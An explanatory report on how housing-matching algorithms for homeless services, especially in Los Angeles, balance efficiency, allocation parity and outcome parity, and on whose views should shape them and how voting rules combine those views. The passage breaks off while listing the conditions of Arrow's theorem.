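# Whose goals should a public-service matching algorithm serve? How stakeholders' views are elicited, combined and built in

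## What a matching system has to be told

Public agencies often have too few subsidised homes, donor organs or places at popular schools to meet people's needs. A matching system is the combination of rules, software and staff that decides who is offered which scarce public resource. Some are little more than a waiting list, while others rank applicants by a score. Researchers have also proposed algorithms that predict how each applicant would fare with each resource and use those predictions to recommend matches. In every case, someone has to decide what the matching should achieve, and the people with a stake in that decision often disagree.

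Homeless services in Los Angeles are a well-studied case. The scarcest resource there is permanent supportive housing, a subsidised home where a client (a person who seeks or receives the service) can stay indefinitely, with case management attached. A lighter alternative, rapid rehousing, subsidises the rent for a limited time. The 2026 count put the number of people without permanent housing in Los Angeles County at 73,040, up 1.2% on the year before, according to LAist's *LA homelessness rose in 2026, official count shows* (2026). Some 49,000 of them live on the streets, by the figures in Crosstown's *Four charts on the Los Angeles homelessness crisis* (2026). Against that, Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025), in *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, count 22,266 permanent housing units, most of them already occupied. (They also give 75,312 as the number of unsheltered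 people in January 2024, which is a slip. That was the total, people in shelters included: HeySoCal's *2025 count shows 2nd straight homelessness decrease in LA area* (2025) reported a combined total of 72,308 for the following year as a 4% fall.)

The agency in charge is changing. The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA) has run the matching system for years, but after a critical audit the county withdrew about $300 million from it and set up its own department, which has a budget of $843 million for 2026–27, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Approves $843M for New Homelessness Department* (2026). In June 2026 the federal housing department, HUD, suspended LAHSA pending an investigation, and LAHSA sued. *LAHSA Settles Federal Suspension Lawsuit with HUD* (Hall, 2026) reports that in October the members of the regional body that coordinates federal homelessness funding chose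 the county department to manage both the matching system and the client database. On 16 November a judge approved a settlement that requires both to move to the county by 31 December 2027. As of December 2026, LAHSA is running the system only until the handover, when the county will inherit whatever goals LAHSA has built into the rules.

### The questionnaire and its score

The federal government requires communities to run a coordinated entry system. Before these systems, help often went to whoever came first. Moon and Guha (2024), in *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research*, divide coordinated entry into four steps: a client reaches an access point, a worker assesses the client's need with a standard tool, the community ranks clients by priority, and someone refers each client to a service. The federal government sets minimum requirements and lets each community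 choose its own tool and priority factors.

Los Angeles picked the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), a 35-question survey from the consultancy OrgCode. Clients answer for themselves, at a shelter or on the street, about their housing history, risks, daily functioning and health. Certain answers earn a point. For example, clients get one point if they usually sleep somewhere other than a shelter, transitional housing or a safe haven, and another if they have been homeless for a year without a break, or four or more times in three years. Scores run from 0 to 17, and a higher score is supposed to mean greater vulnerability.

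At first, a score of 8 or more gave a client priority for supportive housing, a score of 4 to 7 pointed to rapid rehousing, and a lower score meant services only. Case managers worked down from the highest score, according to *Housing Allocation for Homeless Persons*, a project page from the University of Southern California's CAIS. But the score never decided a match alone. Each of the county's eight service regions had a few matchers who also considered what the caseworker told them and any restrictions on the unit, since a funder may reserve housing for veterans, say, or for people with an HIV/AIDS diagnosis. In July 2024, LAHSA took over matching for supportive housing from the regions.

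By then the queue had lost much of its credibility. White clients tended to score higher than non-White clients, and researchers found that the score measured vulnerability poorly. LAHSA adopted a revised questionnaire and made the score one factor in eligibility, so it can help a client qualify for a resource but no longer determines the client's place in line. In 2018, a LAHSA committee found that Black people made up 9% of the county's population and 40% of its homeless population. It also found that Black clients received supportive housing at rates equal to or higher than other groups, but then returned to homelessness much more often. This gap worried the committee, but changing how the questionnaire was scored would not have closed it, because it appeared after clients had been matched with housing.

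OrgCode has repeatedly said that it never intended the tool for matching, and in 2020 it called for alternatives. This is a little hard to reconcile with the score bands, which Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, trace to OrgCode's own recommendations. Their main objection to the bands is that neither the points nor the cut-offs are based on data about what happens to people after they get housing, or about how many units become available. As a result, a community can easily promise supportive housing to far more people than it can house.

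### A proposed replacement

The VI-SPDAT is meant to identify who is worst off. Tang and colleagues ask who would gain most from which resource, which is a different goal, not just a better way to reach the same one.

They begin with the records of 63,764 people who took the questionnaire between 2015 and 2019. They link these to the county's Homeless Management Information System (HMIS), the database where agencies log clients' contacts with shelters, outreach teams and housing programmes. From the linked data they estimate the chance, m_t(x), that a client with characteristics x leaves homelessness under each option t. The options are no housing, rapid rehousing, and two forms of supportive housing that differ mainly in their on-site services and in how a client obtains the unit. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a home, so the estimates rely on comparing similar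 people who were assigned different options. These comparisons are sound only if the data contain every relevant factor that caseworkers considered when making those assignments.

Then comes supply. In the years from which the model learned, there was rapid rehousing for 14.2% of the people assessed and supportive housing, both forms together, for 8.7%. The policy may not exceed these shares in the long run. To keep within them, the optimisation attaches a price μ_t to each resource, roughly the good that the agency forgoes elsewhere by using up one unit. Each client goes to the option with the largest value of

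m_t(x) − μ_t

Leaving a client without housing has a price of zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is only one form of supportive housing, with a price of 25 percentage points, and that rapid rehousing has a price of 6. The table shows each client's chance of leaving homelessness under each option, in per cent, and after the arrow, that chance minus the price.

| Client | No housing | Rapid rehousing | Supportive housing | Assignment |
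|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 → 44 | 80 → 55 | Supportive housing |
| B | 70 | 80 → 74 | 90 → 65 | Rapid rehousing |
| C | 30 | 33 → 27 | 50 → 25 | No housing |

Client C has the worst prospects of the three but gets nothing, because a supportive unit does more for people like A. The unit would still raise C's chances by 20 points, twice what B gains from rapid rehousing. Tang and colleagues looked for this pattern in the Los Angeles data and did not find it, because the most vulnerable clients also tended to benefit most. That is reassuring about those clients in those years, but the rule does not guarantee the same result for others.

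Clients assigned to rapid rehousing or to either form of supportive housing join a queue for it, which makes three queues, and each moves first come, first served. Clients assigned to no housing join none. (Johnston and colleagues, presenting the model to policymakers, described the three queues as services only, rapid rehousing and supportive housing. The mathematics has no queue for services.)

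An agency can add a fairness constraint. Allocation parity means that each group receives the resource at the same rate. Outcome parity means that each group reaches the good result, here leaving homelessness, at the same rate. A system can seldom achieve both. For allocation parity, the policy raises or lowers the amount it subtracts from each group's estimated chances. For outcome parity, it scales those chances up or down before subtracting. Tang and colleagues tested one-sided versions, which require only that minority groups do at least as well as White clients.

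They then ran the policy on people assessed in 2018 and 2019. Under the historical matches, 59.46% left homelessness, compared with 62.53% under the new policy, a difference of roughly 500 people a year. Adding either fairness constraint changed the result by at most 0.02 points. Assignment by VI-SPDAT score, with cut-offs fitted to the data, did about as well as the historical matches. These results are simulated, with fitted models supplying the outcomes that clients would have had under a different assignment, so the figure of 500 is an estimate that depends on those models. Housing nobody gave a rate of 54.25%, and a policy with perfect foresight gave 63.45%. With so few units, even the best possible matching would raise the rate by only about nine points, and the historical matches already achieved more than half of that gain.

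### The choices inside the model

The same mathematics would work for any outcome that an agency can measure. Tang and colleagues chose exits from homelessness, in line with HUD's instructions to Los Angeles, but HMIS does not track exits, so they had to construct a measure. They count a client as a success if no shelter, safe haven or street outreach team enrols them during the following two years. Someone who moves to another county would count, as would someone who keeps sleeping in a car where no outreach worker finds them. This may partly explain why the figure for housing nobody is as high as 54%. Johnston and colleagues describe a 2018 model by Toros and Flaming that instead favours the people whose future costs to public services look highest. An agency could also house the most vulnerable people first, as LAHSA has wanted to do, and accept fewer exits if necessary.

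Whoever writes the constraints decides which groups to compare, on what measure, and how large a gap to tolerate. Tang and colleagues compared racial groups because race is a central concern in Los Angeles, but the same formula would work for age, gender or disability. Since the constraint adjusts prices or chances for each group, two clients who differ only in race can end up in different queues. Some people will see this as repairing an injustice and others as discrimination, and better data will not settle that disagreement. Leaving the constraint out is also a choice, and apparently the usual one. Moon and Guha reviewed 57 papers on algorithms for homelessness and found that only nine examined fairness or bias.

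The choice of data is less visible. HMIS often has the wrong move-in dates for supportive housing, so Tang and colleagues added 100 days to each to avoid counting people who were still waiting to move in as failures. One policymaker told Johnston and colleagues that the database does not necessarily record a client's exact disability, so a man with a prosthetic leg and asthma may look much like a man with schizophrenia and serious lung disease. Another pointed out that Hispanic people receive street outreach at lower rates than they experience homelessness, which leaves some of them out of the records. Some answers to the questionnaire are probably inflated, because clients and case managers know that a high score can lead to housing.

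Someone must also decide what to tell clients. Los Angeles agencies now keep parts of the process from them. Johnston and colleagues report that agencies do this to protect clients, manage their expectations or stop them gaming the system. Queues would let agencies tell clients more, such as their place in line and perhaps an estimated wait. Average waits were 18 to 30 days in Tang and colleagues' simulations, compared with 213 to 373 days in the historical data. The simulated waits are probably shorter because the policy sends each queue only about as many people as there are units. More than three quarters of clients would not be in any queue, and agencies would have to decide whether and how to tell them.

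A matching system also needs rules on who can override it. One policymaker told Johnston and colleagues that when a politician calls about a particular client, staff have to act, whatever the client's score. Clients can decline any offer, which gives them a kind of veto. An agency that lets caseworkers overrule the algorithm can use what they know about a client, but it also brings back some of the luck and favouritism that the algorithm was supposed to reduce.

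### Who has a claim to choose

Policymakers, who set the rules or directly advise on them, see the whole system, including funding conditions, regional boundaries and the number of units. They answer for the results and could lose public trust or their agency's role, as LAHSA has. Providers, the organisations that deliver the service, know which buildings are well run and which agencies keep poor records. A small provider with patchy data has reason to worry about an algorithm that learns from data, because the provider's clients could be ranked lower through no fault of their own.

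Caseworkers, outreach workers and matchers know things about clients that are never entered in the database, for instance that a man who has spent years in jail will find a crowded shelter unbearable. A matching algorithm could relieve these frontline workers of tedious work, but it could also take some of their jobs or leave them to explain to clients decisions they did not make.

Clients stand to lose most, since a bad rule can mean more years on the street for them. They know what they need and which offers they would turn down. Former clients know how their placements turned out, which the agencies mostly do not. One policymaker complained to Johnston and colleagues that the system records a person as housed, with little follow-up on whether the match was any good. These groups overlap. Of the 13 policymakers in that study, four had worked as matchers or caseworkers and two had been homeless.

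A desired property is something that any of these people wants the system to achieve or respect, such as more people housed or equal shares across groups. It becomes a design principle when a particular community adopts it as binding on its system. The specification is the exact objective, constraints, data and human powers that put the design principles into effect. Tang and colleagues' model is most of a specification.

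Turning stakeholders' views into a specification takes two steps, elicitation and aggregation. Elicitation is any method for finding out what stakeholders want, from an open-ended interview to a long series of pairwise comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two options. Aggregation combines several people's preferences into one ranking, set of weights or decision. Suppose a county official would give up 50 exits a year to close the racial gap in returns to homelessness, and a former client would give up none. Elicitation can reveal both answers, but the software accepts only one constraint, so an aggregation rule has to produce it, even if the rule is simply that the official decides.

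## Which desired properties cannot be had together

Better data can settle some disputes about a matching system, such as whether a new rule would house more veterans. But an official and a former client can agree on every prediction and still want different rules, because no rule can have all the properties they care about, however accurate the algorithm is.

### One hundred units, three answers

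Suppose two groups of 100 people share 100 housing units, and the effect of a unit is known exactly. People in group 1 leave homelessness at a rate of 0.9 with a unit and 0.5 without. In group 2 the rates are 0.7 and 0.2. So a unit raises a person's chance of leaving homelessness by 0.4 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 2.

Write b_g for the rate at which group g leaves homelessness without units, τ_g for what a unit adds, and s_g for the share of the group that gets one. The share of the group that leaves homelessness is

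y_g = b_g + s_g τ_g

The properties that people usually ask for are then short to state:

- Efficiency: make total exits, 100y_1 + 100y_2, as large as possible.
- Allocation parity: s_1 = s_2.
- Outcome parity: y_1 = y_2.
- Priority for the worst off: either serve the group with the lowest b_g first, or make the smaller of y_1 and y_2 as large as possible.

| Units (group 1 / group 2) | Exits, group 1 | Exits, group 2 | Total exits | Goal met |
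|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 70 | 45 | 115 | Allocation parity |
| 22 / 78 | 58.8 | 59 | 117.8 | Outcome parity (nearly) |
| 0 / 100 | 50 | 70 | 120 | Efficiency |

Moving a unit from group 1 to group 2 adds a tenth of an exit, so the most efficient allocation gives group 1 no units. Group 1 gets fifty, twenty-two or no units depending on the goal, and all three goals are defensible.

Priority for the worst off can mean two different goals. If it means serving the people with the worst prospects first, group 2 gets all 100 units and group 1 becomes the worse-off group, at 50% against 70%. If it means raising the lowest outcome as far as possible, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls, the agency gives about 22 units to group 1 and 78 to group 2, because giving group 2 any more would leave group 1 with the lower outcome.

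### Equal shares and equal outcomes

Jo, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems*, give the exact condition under which a policy can have both kinds of parity. If s is the share of each group that gets a unit, both hold only when

(τ_2 − τ_1) s = b_1 − b_2

The right side is group 1's head start. The left side is how much of that head start group 2 makes up by gaining more from the same share of housing. In the example, the left side is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and the right side is 0.30. Even with 200 units, one for everybody, 90% of group 1 but only 70% of group 2 would be out of homelessness. The two sides match only if the worse-off group gains more from housing by exactly the right amount, and an agency controls neither the gains nor the head start.

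The result assumes that housing does not reduce anyone's expected chances, and that the agency can change who gets a unit but not how well the units work. The second assumption may not hold. If group 2 does worse in housing because its members get less support after moving in, more support would raise τ_2. But in the example, more support alone could not close the gap. With half of each group housed, group 2 would need an impossible success rate of 1.2 with a unit.

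The condition also works with group averages. If people within a group differ in how much they gain, an agency could narrow the gap while keeping the shares equal by picking the members of group 2 who gain most. Picking the members of group 1 who gain least would narrow the gap further, but few people would consider that fair.

A natural compromise is to give people with the same vulnerability score the same chance of a housing unit, whatever their group. Jo and colleagues show that this does not guarantee equal outcomes either, even when the score perfectly predicts how people would fare without housing, because the groups contain different mixes of scores and the score does not measure how much housing helps. An agency that also uses estimates of how much each person would gain can keep outcome gaps between groups at least as small, and sometimes make them smaller. Using other personal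 characteristics can reduce the gaps further, and using group membership reduces them most, although anti-discrimination rules usually prohibit it.

Even if the agency uses group membership, it needs enough units to achieve outcome parity. Group 2 needs 60 units to reach the 50% that group 1 reaches with none, so the agency cannot equalise outcomes with only 59.

Parity also depends on what counts as an allocation. Jo and colleagues distinguish the resource an agency recommends for a client from the one the client receives. Los Angeles caseworkers described numerous cases in which Black clients were recommended for housing but no landlord would accept them. An agency could therefore reach parity in its recommendations but not in the housing clients receive.

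Because of these results, Johnston and colleagues showed policymakers two versions of the proposed Los Angeles policy, one for each kind of parity, rather than a single fair one. Although the two parities are incompatible, imposing either one alone barely reduced the number of exits in the Los Angeles simulations, so the difficulty there is choosing between them.

### Gains and losses

People who agree to compare outcomes must still choose a baseline. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022) examine two in *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*. Improvement is how much better a person does than under the least helpful option, and regret is how much worse they do than under the most helpful one.

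Take the equal split again. Group 1's average improvement is 20 percentage points and group 2's is 25, so group 2 seems to be the favoured group. But group 1's average regret is also 20 points and group 2's is 25, which makes group 1 look favoured. For any one person, improvement and regret add up to the distance between the best and worst options, whatever that person receives. If the average distance is D_g, the average improvement I_g and the average regret R_g, then under every possible policy

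(I_2 − I_1) + (R_2 − R_1) = D_2 − D_1

Both gaps can be zero only if the two groups have the same D. Otherwise, closing one gap opens the other.

Mashiat and colleagues checked whether this happens with real assignments, using records of 3,375 households from one metropolitan area between 2007 and 2014. The households had received emergency shelter, rapid rehousing or transitional housing (up to two years' accommodation with case management). An existing model estimated each household's chance of staying out of the homeless system for two years under each service. The gap between the best and worst service averaged 7 percentage points for households without children and 4 for those with children. The actual assignments favoured households without children by 1.3 points when judged by improvement, but favoured households with children by 1.6 points when judged by regret. They also favoured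 Black men over White men by improvement, and White men over Black men by regret.

These differences are small and rest on predicted outcomes, so they are weak evidence that the agency treated anyone badly. But they show that an auditor could reach opposite verdicts on the same assignments without making a mistake.

Even the choice between subtracting and dividing exit rates can change which group appears to gain more. If group 1 gets 60 units and group 2 gets 40, group 1's exit rate rises by 24 percentage points and group 2's by 20. But group 2's rate doubles, from 20% to 40%, while group 1's rises by about half.

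Maximising total benefit can favour groups whose outcomes vary more from person to person. In one of Mashiat and colleagues' simulations, two groups had the same average outcomes under each service, but outcomes varied more within one group. The allocation with the highest total benefit gave 65% of that group their best service, compared with 46% of the other.

### Need against expected benefit

Group 2 in the example is worse off and also gains more from a unit, so need and expected benefit both favour group 2. If group 2's success rate with a unit were 0.5 instead of 0.7, maximising exits would mean giving all 100 units to group 1. This would produce 110 exits, with 90% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 leaving homelessness. Serving the neediest first would instead give every unit to group 2. This would produce ten fewer exits but, in this case, would also make the groups equal, with 50 exits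 from each.

Mashiat and colleagues note that US federal policy tells communities to serve the most vulnerable, but measures homeless services by how many people return to homelessness. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) formally models the tension between these goals. In each period, two households arrive and one unit is available. The default rule gives the unit to the household with the lower welfare, but a caseworker can use discretion to raise total welfare by choosing the household that would gain more.

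Some places prioritize people by need. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026) describes a large US county that sorts people into priority queues by their predicted risk of homelessness and hands out public housing units in order of arrival. Such a risk score does not estimate how receiving a unit would change a person's outcome.

How often the two goals conflict seems to vary by place. They mostly coincided in the Los Angeles data, but results were more mixed in St. Louis, where Kube, Das and Fowler studied 10,043 households for *Community- and Data-Driven Homelessness Prevention and Service Delivery*. They predicted each household's chance of returning to the system under each available service, then worked with community partners on rules for which households should get which services.

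Transitional housing lowered predicted returns by 6.1 points compared with rapid rehousing for households with at least two of three problems (alcohol, drugs, disability). Families with children but without such combined problems did better in rapid rehousing, by 3.2 points. Households with mental health problems did relatively worse in transitional housing, which surprised the researchers. A ranking by vulnerability would probably have moved many of these households towards the most intensive service.

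In simulations, rules based on these patterns reduced returns by only one percentage point compared with what St. Louis did. Assigning each household to the service that most reduced its chance of returning achieved a reduction of 2.2 points, or 113 households, but raised the budget by a quarter. With gains this small, a community might reasonably give up some expected benefit to keep a promise to the people who are worst off.

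### What the score predicts

Need and benefit have to be measured, and a score can only predict something that appears in the records. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania ranks people for housing by adding up three predictions for the next twelve months: an inpatient mental health stay, a jail booking, and four or more emergency room visits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that client D's chances are 10%, 50% and 10%, and client E's are 30%, 5% and 30%. D ranks first, with 70 against 65. If the county dropped jail bookings from the sum, E would rank first, with 60 against 20.

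Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, measure how much such choices matter. They treat the score as a weighted sum,

score(x) = α_1 ŷ_1(x) + α_2 ŷ_2(x) + … + α_K ŷ_K(x)

where each ŷ_k is the prediction for one outcome and the weights α_k add up to 1. Then they ask who can move in or out of the group selected for help as the weights change.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues used data from a hospital, not a housing agency, and the data are partly synthetic, built to resemble real patient records. The hospital had offered extra care to patients in the top 3% of predicted healthcare costs. Earlier research had found this unfair to Black patients, who tended to incur lower costs than equally ill White patients. The team trained separate models to predict total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic illnesses. On most measures, the amounts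 of cost and illness captured in the three models' top 3% were within five percentage points of one another, but the share of Black patients differed by more than ten points.

Changing the weights on the three outcomes could alter the decision for nearly 5% of patients. Keeping one outcome and swapping in slightly less accurate models could alter it for only about 1 to 2%. In these data, then, the choice of what to predict mattered more than the choice of model. However, when the hospital could help 10% of patients, more than half of those selected stayed the same under any weights. A community could use this test to find the clients whose place depends on its choice of outcome, and spend its time on them.

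### Strict priority or fixed shares

Once a community has ranked its categories of people, it still has to decide how much a higher rank is worth. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two basic designs. A strict hierarchy serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next, until the units run out. Weighted prioritisation gives each category a fixed portion of the units. Category i gets

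R_i = B × w_i / (w_1 + … + w_K)

where B is the number of units and w_i is the category's weight. The weights apply to categories. They do not add up to a score for each person, as Allegheny's predictions do.

For the two groups at the start of this section, a strict hierarchy with group 2 on top gives group 2 all 100 units. Weights of 70 for group 2 and 30 for group 1 give group 2 70 units and group 1 30. That split produces 117 exits from homelessness, covering 62% of group 1 and 55% of group 2.

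The designs also differ in who loses out when more people join a category. In a hierarchy, people who join the top category take units from people at the cut-off lower down. With fixed shares, newcomers reduce the chances only of people in their own category.

Moon and Guha simulated both designs with October 2024 shelter counts from a large North American city. The hierarchy put families before single adults, and the weighted version gave families 70% of the weight. Neither rule mentioned refugee status, but refugee claimants made up a larger share of families than of single adults. With housing for 5% of the shelter population, the hierarchy housed 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of non-refugees. A policymaker might overlook a gap of about one percentage point, but it made refugees 26% more likely to get a home. The weighted version cut this relative gap to 13%.

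When units are very scarce, a small change in two groups' rates of getting a home can greatly change the ratio between them. If one group's rate is 40% and another's is 1%, the first group is 40 times as likely to get a home. If both rates rise by one percentage point, the ratio falls to about 20, although the gap is still 39 points. Part of what Moon and Guha call explosive disparity is this arithmetic, which does not reflect a sudden change in how many people get help.

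The simulation is deliberately simple. It covers one round of allocation, uses arbitrary weights, and leaves units empty when a category cannot use them, which few housing agencies would accept. How far the weighted design softens strict priority depends on the weights the community chooses. Heavier weights on families would bring it closer to the hierarchy.

### Whose benefit counts

All of the formulas so far assume that the agency and its clients share one measure of success. But if a client moves in with an abusive relative, the agency may count that as a success when the client does not.

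*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) gives separate utilities to the decision-maker, the people it decides about, and a social planner. The decision-maker's utility might be a bank's profit, while the people's utilities can differ by group. The planner judges how well off each group ends up. An egalitarian planner wants the sum of the differences between groups to be small, and a Rawlsian planner looks only at the group that does worst. The paper then plots the policies that cannot be improved for the decision-maker without becoming worse by the planner's measure.

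In German credit data, a bank whose lending rules could differ by group could satisfy the Rawlsian planner and keep about 98% of its maximum utility. It kept less than 75% when it had to remove all inequality between groups.

Gupta and colleagues also tested randomized policies, which give applicants near the cut-off a probability of approval instead of a definite approval or rejection. These often improved the trade-off for the egalitarian planner but did little for the Rawlsian one. Randomization helps because, when the software has the same information about everyone in group 1, a fixed rule can house only all of them or none. Housing 22 of them requires a lottery or a queue.

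The evidence comes from lending, hiring and sepsis care, not housing. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they set the value of each outcome to each party themselves. To apply the method to a matching system, someone would first have to find out what clients gain or lose from each kind of offer.

### What the formulas leave open

The mathematics can show that a policy conflicts with the reasons given for it. Anyone who cares only about total exits and the gap in outcomes should reject the 50/50 split, because the 22/78 split does better on both. Anyone who defends equal shares has to value equal treatment in itself or distrust the estimates.

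Distrust is a reasonable ground for preferring equal shares, because an agency can check them by counting, while the other splits depend on knowing how people would have fared without a unit. If group 2's true success rate with a unit were 0.59 instead of 0.70, the efficient policy would switch from giving group 2 every unit to giving it none.

The choice between 22/78 and 0/100 is a value judgment and cannot be calculated. Moving to 0/100 gains about two exits but opens a 20-point gap in group 2's favour. Someone who counts every exit equally will choose 0/100, while someone who wants the groups to end up level will choose 22/78. A person who sees group 2's low starting rate as the result of past discrimination may welcome the gap. Jo and colleagues leave that decision to policymakers and ask researchers to help the community understand why it has to be made.

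## Whose view counts, and how conflicting views can be combined

Letting policymakers choose between splits such as 22/78 and 0/100 is already a decision about whose view counts. A community needs a reason for including some people in the decision and excluding others, and a way to reach one answer when those included disagree.

### Grounds for having a say

The most popular reason for giving people a say in a decision is that it affects them. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, describes the intuition that people who have no say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are at the mercy of forces they can hardly control. The political scientist Robert Dahl turned this into a rule that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, report that Dahl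 thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion, but that he almost immediately listed its troubling consequences.

It is hard to identify who is affected, because that depends on what gets decided and even on what is on the agenda. If an agency only discusses how to rank families, single adults may seem unaffected, although some of them would have been housed under a different agenda. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, therefore includes everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect. He accepts that this means nearly everyone in the world. He argues that including too many people does no harm, because those with no stake in an outcome will vote at random and their votes will cancel out.

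People who needed the service and never reached it clearly count as affected, but nobody knows whom to invite. Goodin considers guardians for people who cannot vote, such as children and future generations. A guardian needs to know what those people want and be willing to act on it, even against the guardian's own interests. A former client who slept rough for years before an outreach worker found him might be a good guardian for people the service has missed. A provider has more reason to favour the clients it already serves.

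Former clients have a weaker claim of their own on this ground than one might expect, because a new rule matters to them mainly if they become homeless again. Goodin worries that expatriates who keep their vote might vote at random. Former clients are unlikely to do that, since someone who waited four years for a home may want the rule to reward waiting, regardless of how that affects the people now in line.

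The principle also seems to give a say to people who shouldn't have one. ANU's *Thesis Proposal Review* gives the example of Sherlock, who bets Mycroft £500 that Mary will accept John's offer of marriage. Mary's answer affects Sherlock, but that gives him no right to influence it. A landlord who bought a building hoping for a supportive housing contract is in a similar position.

A narrower ground for having a say is being subject to the decision. Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, sets out a version on which only people subject to a decision are entitled to take part in it. Applied to matching, this would oddly favour staff over the people who need homes, because matchers and contracted providers have to follow the rule, while clients can decline any offer and people who never reached the service receive no orders at all. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024),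 in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that the all-subjected principle works best as part of the all-affected principle, which has to supplement it anyway.

People can also have a claim to a say because of what they know. Battisti and Mannelli (2025), in *Who decides who goes first?*, distinguish setting the criteria for rationing health care from applying them, and ask who should set them. A doctor at the bedside knows the patient, which helps in applying a criterion. But if each doctor set their own criteria, similar patients would get different treatment for reasons nobody could inspect. A committee of doctors would be more consistent but would lack legal and ethical expertise. Adding experts in law and ethics still would not settle disagreements about values, because there is no accepted method for resolving them as there is for questions of fact. Battisti and Mannelli give the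 final decision to a political representative, with the experts advising but not voting.

By this reasoning, caseworkers should apply the rules and advise on them. Former clients should also advise, because they know how their placements turned out, and so should people who never reached the service, because they know what kept them away. The weak point is that advising is hard to separate from deciding. In the Los Angeles model, the choice of how to count a success seemed technical, but it partly determined the policy's purpose.

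Taxpayers' best claim to a say is that they pay for the housing. This justifies a say over the size of the budget more than over the matching rule, because 100 units cost much the same whoever lives in them. In a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024), Goodin suggests that people affected by only some of a government's laws could vote on just those laws, as in a federation. Taxpayers might then vote on how much housing to buy but not on who gets it. Another problem with basing a say on payment is that if people had a say in proportion to what they paid, those who most need the housing would have almost none.

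Elected officials and the people they appoint can claim a democratic mandate that in principle covers everybody, including taxpayers, former clients and people who never reached the service. But people without permanent housing make up less than 1% of Los Angeles County residents, so a politician could lose all their votes with little electoral effect. Battisti and Mannelli suggest giving opposition politicians seats beside the governing majority, which helps only if one of the parties speaks for homeless people. A mandate is a good reason to let an official make the final decision, but it doesn't justify making that decision without hearing the people with most to lose.

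### A procedure the losers could accept

Norman Daniels and James Sabin expect people to keep disagreeing about rationing, and ask what would make a decision fair even to those who lose by it. Their framework dates from a 1997 article on health insurers, and *Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels and Sabin, 2008) updates it. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, lists the framework's four conditions. The decision must rest on reasons that fair-minded people can agree are relevant. The decision and the reasons must be public. People must be able to challenge the decision and get it revised, and someone must enforce these three conditions.

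Los Angeles agencies break the publicity condition when they keep parts of the matching process from clients. The framework is less clear about who must take part. Ontario's programme for reducing waiting times involved many stakeholders but not the public. According to *Public involvement in the priority setting activities*, this left no way to know whether the experts had chosen the reasons the public would have chosen.

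Critics have also asked how anyone can tell which reasons are relevant. Battisti and Mannelli require only that reasons be impartial, logically sound and consistent with the evidence, with their assumptions stated openly. The arguments for equal shares, equal outcomes and the most exits could probably all meet that standard, so people following a fair procedure would still have to vote on which goal to choose.

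### Nine people and three designs

Design A is the 0/100 split, design B the 22/78 split and design C the 50/50 split. A produces the most exits from homelessness, B nearly equal outcomes, and C equal shares. In an invented example, nine people rank the designs as follows.

| Group | People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policymakers | 4 | A | B | C |
| Providers | 3 | C | B | A |
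| Clients | 2 | B | C | A |

Under plurality, each person names a favourite. A wins with four votes, although five of the nine people rank it last. In a runoff, the top two, A and C, advance to a second round, where the clients switch to C and it wins 5–4.

The Borda count, which one food-donation service used to combine its stakeholders' views, awards points by rank. With three designs, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. B wins with 11 points, and A and C get 8 each. Pairwise majority compares two designs at a time, and B wins again, beating A 5–4 and C 6–3.

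So the same preferences can make any of the three designs win, depending on the voting rule. Plurality counts only first choices, which hurts a compromise like B that is nobody's last choice.

If each group has one vote in total, each policymaker's vote counts for a quarter, each provider's for a third and each client's for a half.

| Rule | Every person counts equally | Every group counts equally |
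|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | Three-way tie |
| Runoff | C | B or C, depending on how the tie is broken |
| Borda count | B (A 8, B 11, C 8) | B (A 2, B 4, C 3) |
| Pairwise majority | B | B |

A loses its only win, which depended on there being four policymakers. On a real panel, that number may depend on little more than who accepted the invitation, which is a fair reason to weight by group. But group weights aren't neutral either, because they give a few dozen officials as much influence as tens of thousands of clients, and someone has to assign each person to a group, even people who belong to more than one.

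Another option is to weight people's votes by their stake in the decision. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to one person, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail 2–1 if votes are equal, so everybody loses on the proposal they care about most, but all three pass if votes are proportional to stakes. Angell and Huseby conclude that a person's vote on a decision should weigh as much as that decision affects her interests, whatever votes she has on other decisions.

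Angell and Huseby reject two rival schemes. Goodin and Tanasoca would give everyone the same total voting power to spread over all the decisions that affect them. Angell and Huseby object that this equalises votes when the point is to give people control over their own lives. For a homeless client, the practical difference from Angell and Huseby's own scheme may be small, since she could put most of her power into housing while an official spread his over many decisions. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give extra weight to people who have less than justice entitles them to. Angell and Huseby reply that disadvantaged people may vote for policies that leave them worse off, and that anyone setting the weights must first decide what justice requires, which is part of what people are voting about.

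If each client's vote in the example counted three times, B would win under all four rules. But someone would have to choose that weight, and Angell and Huseby concede that an official body might find it very difficult to gather data on people's stakes.

### What no voting rule can do

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a cleverer rule would not remove the problem. His theorem covers any method by which a finite group turns its members' rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Arrow set these conditions:

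- The method works for any rankings that people might hold.
- The result is consistent: if X is above Y and Y is above Z, then X is above Z.
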